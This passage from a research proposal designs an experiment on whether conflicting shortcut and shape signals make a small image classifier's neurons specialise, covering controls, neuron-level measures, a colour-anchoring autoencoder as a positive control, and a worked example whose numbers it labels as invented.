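| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Domino (vehicles paired with digits) | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

Chance alone would produce overlaps this small, so they don't show that training kept the two sets apart, although Qiu and colleagues read them as evidence of two separate subnetworks. *NeuronTune* (2025), which also examined neurons using photographs of land and water birds, warns that a neuron typically represents a mixture of the two kinds of signal.

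Theory offers some support for the conjecture. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a task whose label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input agrees with the label in most examples. The paper proves that when exceptions are extremely rare, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons learns the third input first, which suppresses the true rule within its neurons. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns both and its neurons split into separate groups.

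More conflict therefore went with more separation, as the conjecture predicts. But the network for which exceptions were very rare had barely learned the second signal, so it had little to separate. In a fair test, every network must learn both signals.

Two other studies are mainly useful for designing the experiment. Barsbey and colleagues define a version of their selectivity score for the misleading signal, which would allow each neuron's preference for colour to be compared with its preference for digit. However, their experiments vary the learning rate, not the amount of conflict. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, assume that separate subnetworks already exist. They found that networks trained on coloured digits relied more on colour when the images were noisier and less when training used smaller batches, so a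 test should hold image noise and batch size constant.

### Images that differ only in their pairings

This section proposes a design and reports no results. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one circle or square at a random position on a black background. The shape determines the label. Its colour is red (1, 0, 0), green (0, 1, 0) or grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which all have the same average brightness. Circles and squares have the same area, so they differ only near their edges. Colour is the stronger signal because changing it affects every pixel of the shape.

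The training sets differ only in how colour is paired with shape. Each has 2,500 red, 2,500 green and 5,000 grey images, with as many circles as squares overall.

| Condition | Red circles | Red squares | Green circles | Green squares | Opposing pulls from red images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 70/30 | 1,750 | 750 | 750 | 1,750 | 525 each way |
| Always agrees | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | None |
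| Unrelated | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 625 each way |

The last column shows the earlier balance-point calculation for a network that can detect red but not yet shape. For the split condition, the calculation is 1,750 × 0.3 = 750 × 0.7 = 525.

Conflict is strongest in the unrelated condition, where colour is useless, so colour specialists should be common there if conflict alone creates them. If they appear only when colour is useful, the informative comparison is between the split condition and the one where colour always agrees. Colour is less useful in the split condition, so finding more specialists there would be hard to explain without conflict.

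The grey images make every network learn shape. Qiu and colleagues calculated that once part of a network has fitted a shortcut, the gradient for the true signal is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. This factor is 0.84 when λ is 70% and zero when λ is 100%. Without grey images, the network trained on colours that always agree with the label might never learn shape, and its colour neurons would look exclusive only because there was no shape signal for them to respond to.

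A remaining confounder is that red squares and green circles never occur when colour always agrees, and Dorrell and colleagues' work on range suggests that missing combinations can by themselves favour mixed neurons. A fourth condition would use the same images as the split condition but relabel the 1,500 exceptions, so that every red shape is labelled "circle" and every green shape "square". If the split networks still differ from networks trained in this condition, the labels cause the difference. If they don't, the result is ambiguous, because relabelling moves the conflict from colour to shape.

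### What to record

A suitable network has two convolutional layers of 32 ReLU neurons, an average over positions and two outputs. The researcher trains it with full-batch gradient descent from ten sets of starting weights, using each set once in every condition. The researcher saves checkpoints often at the start, when raw colours tend to dominate training.

At each checkpoint, the network sees a test set with equal numbers of all six combinations of colour and shape. The researcher records four things:

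- how much of the variance in each neuron's response comes from colour, from shape and from their interaction
- the number of exclusive colour neurons, for which these three sources explain at least half the variance and colour supplies at least 95% of the explained part
- the similarity between neurons, measured as the average size of the correlation between two neurons' responses
- the angle between the gradients that red circles and red squares produce for each neuron

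The second measure tests exclusivity and the third tests differentiation, since a layer can have either without the other. The fourth checks the set-up, because the experiment tests the conjecture only if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions early in the split condition.

Counting neurons one by one is safer than estimating what share of a layer belongs to each signal. The shares have to add up to 100%, so a gain for one signal forces a loss elsewhere, even if no neuron has become more exclusive. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimates such shares from pairs of images with the same shape or the same texture. Using this kind of measure, *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found that models with more shape neurons had correspondingly fewer texture neurons, while 50–55% of neurons belonged to neither group.

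A red-minus-green neuron would also count as an exclusive colour neuron here. Testing with yellow shapes can distinguish it from a neuron that reads only the red channel.

### Controls

The experiment needs untrained networks as a baseline because colour changes many more pixels than shape does, so even random weights could produce neurons that meet the 95% rule. Only the number of such neurons above this baseline is evidence about training. Random directions in the trained layer provide a second baseline, as in the earlier rotation experiments.

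A second set of runs uses a learning rate low enough to avoid oscillation, with proportionally more steps. If the difference between conditions disappears, oscillation probably contributes to it. If it persists, opposing gradients may be enough to cause it without oscillation. Starting runs at both rates from a shared checkpoint, as in the branching experiment by Kwag and colleagues, would show whether oscillation matters after the neurons have begun to separate.

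### A network built to hold red in one place

Finding no exclusive neurons means little unless the score can detect one that is known to exist. The networks in Fraser and Wielopolski's *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) could serve as a positive control. Each is an autoencoder that takes a single colour as three numbers and compresses it through 16 hidden units to a code of four numbers. It then scales the code to length 1 and reconstructs the colour through another 16 hidden units.

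During training, an extra penalty pulled the codes of colours labelled "red" towards (1, 0, 0, 0). The penalty was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the code and that target. The labels were deliberately sparse and noisy. Only about 83 of 96,064 training samples had a label, and even pure red was labelled red 8% of the time. In the main experiments with this design, a similar penalty kept vivid colours within the first two dimensions. All 60 training runs produced the intended arrangement.

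Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of a code that points towards red, and ablation sets all the weights into and out of the first dimension to zero. The table gives the increase in mean squared reconstruction error. For comparison, replacing pure red with mid-grey would give an error of 0.25.

| Colour | Suppression, red attracted | Ablation, red attracted | Ablation, dimension reserved for red |
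|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With attraction alone, red shared its dimension with its complement, cyan, which settled at the negative end, so ablating the dimension destroyed both colours. To reserve the dimension for red, Fraser and Wielopolski used a five-number code and added penalties that pushed all colours away from that dimension and from its negative end. These penalties outweighed the attraction of red early in training, but not later.

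The results in the table come from the most selective of the best-performing networks in each set of 60. The selectivity of ablation varied considerably between runs with the reserved dimension, so a researcher should check each control network before relying on it.

Earlier work from the same project shows that the arrangement needs little guidance. In *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, anchoring red to a point and vivid colours to a plane was enough for the other hues to form a colour wheel. *Experiment 2.5*, a notebook with a single training run, removed the plane constraint. The wheel disappeared, but red stayed at its anchor. Suppressing red raised the largest error from 0.00028 to 0.23, while the median error rose only from 0.000014 to 0.000022.

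The two designs can serve as controls for the score, which should class the reserved dimension as exclusive to red and the attraction-only dimension as a contrast between red and cyan. Codes in both designs can be negative, unlike ReLU responses, so the researcher should also anchor red to one neuron in the shape classifier. Passing these checks would validate the score, but it would not show what happens in ordinary training, where no penalty assigns red to a particular dimension or neuron.

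### Possible outcomes

| Result in the split condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| More exclusive colour neurons and lower similarity than in the always-agrees and relabelled conditions | Support for both differentiation and exclusivity |
| Lower similarity, but no more exclusive neurons | Conflict differentiates neurons without making them specialists |
| More exclusive neurons, but no lower similarity | Conflict produces specialists, perhaps many near-copies |
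| More exclusive neurons than in the unrelated condition only | Neurons specialise in colour because it is useful |
| Colour responses rise, then fade | Training suppresses the opposing signal |
| Colour neurons respond to red minus green | One signal per neuron, but not one colour channel |
| No more exclusive neurons than in untrained networks | The images or the scoring rule explain the count |

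Qiu and colleagues' results at 60% suggest that suppression is a serious possibility at 70%, so the early checkpoints matter as much as the final one.

Difference neurons are also likely to appear, with or without conflict. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) examined autoencoders for whole images. When the compressed code had only three channels, one controlled brightness and the other two controlled colour contrasts. Autoencoders are trained to reproduce their input, so conflict between class labels can't explain this arrangement.

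### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the researcher decides in advance that the claim of exclusivity is supported only if conflict adds at least three exclusive colour neurons, about a tenth of the second layer. These invented counts are for that layer at the end of training.

| Starting weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
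| Split 70/30 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Always agrees | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.4 |

Neurons in the same network influence one another, so this is a sample of ten pairs of networks, not 320 pairs of neurons. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.26, and the 95% confidence interval for ten pairs is

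0.4 ± 2.26 × 1.26/√10 = −0.5 to 1.3

Calculating the other intervals in the same way might give the following, also invented.

| Split condition compared with | Difference in exclusive neurons | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.3) | −0.10 (−0.14 to −0.06) |
| Same images, relabelled | −0.3 (−1.3 to 0.7) | −0.07 (−0.11 to −0.03) |
| Unrelated | 3.5 (2.1 to 4.9) | −0.09 (−0.13 to −0.05) |

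These results would mean that conflict over colour differentiated the neurons but did not make them specialists. The first interval for exclusive neurons lies well below three, so the experiment ruled out the effect it was designed to detect, which is more informative than failing to find it. Similarity fell even compared with networks trained on identical images, so the labels must have caused the drop.

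The first row shows that the count of exclusive neurons is about as high when colour is useful and there is no conflict. An experiment with only the unrelated condition for comparison, where colour is useless, would not reveal this, and the extra 3.5 exclusive neurons in the last row would be mistaken for good evidence for the conjecture.

### From a small network to a large one

This network has 32 neurons in a layer and only two signals to represent. Large networks probably have far more useful signals than neurons, and the toy models of superposition suggest that this makes signals more likely to share neurons. So even if neurons specialise here, they might not in a large network. A negative result would be just as hard to extrapolate, because large networks have many conflicts between signals, and some may separate neurons more effectively than this one.

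The number of classes could also matter, because Kwag and colleagues suggest that several directions of high curvature compete when there are many classes. Pretraining matters too. Qiu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive than randomly initialised ones to how often a shortcut agreed with the label, and many practical image models start from similar pretraining.

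Repeating the experiment with more signals, then more classes, then pretrained weights would show which of these affects the result. The number of signals should come first, because raising it past 32 would directly test whether exclusive neurons still appear when the layer has too few neurons to give each signal its own.
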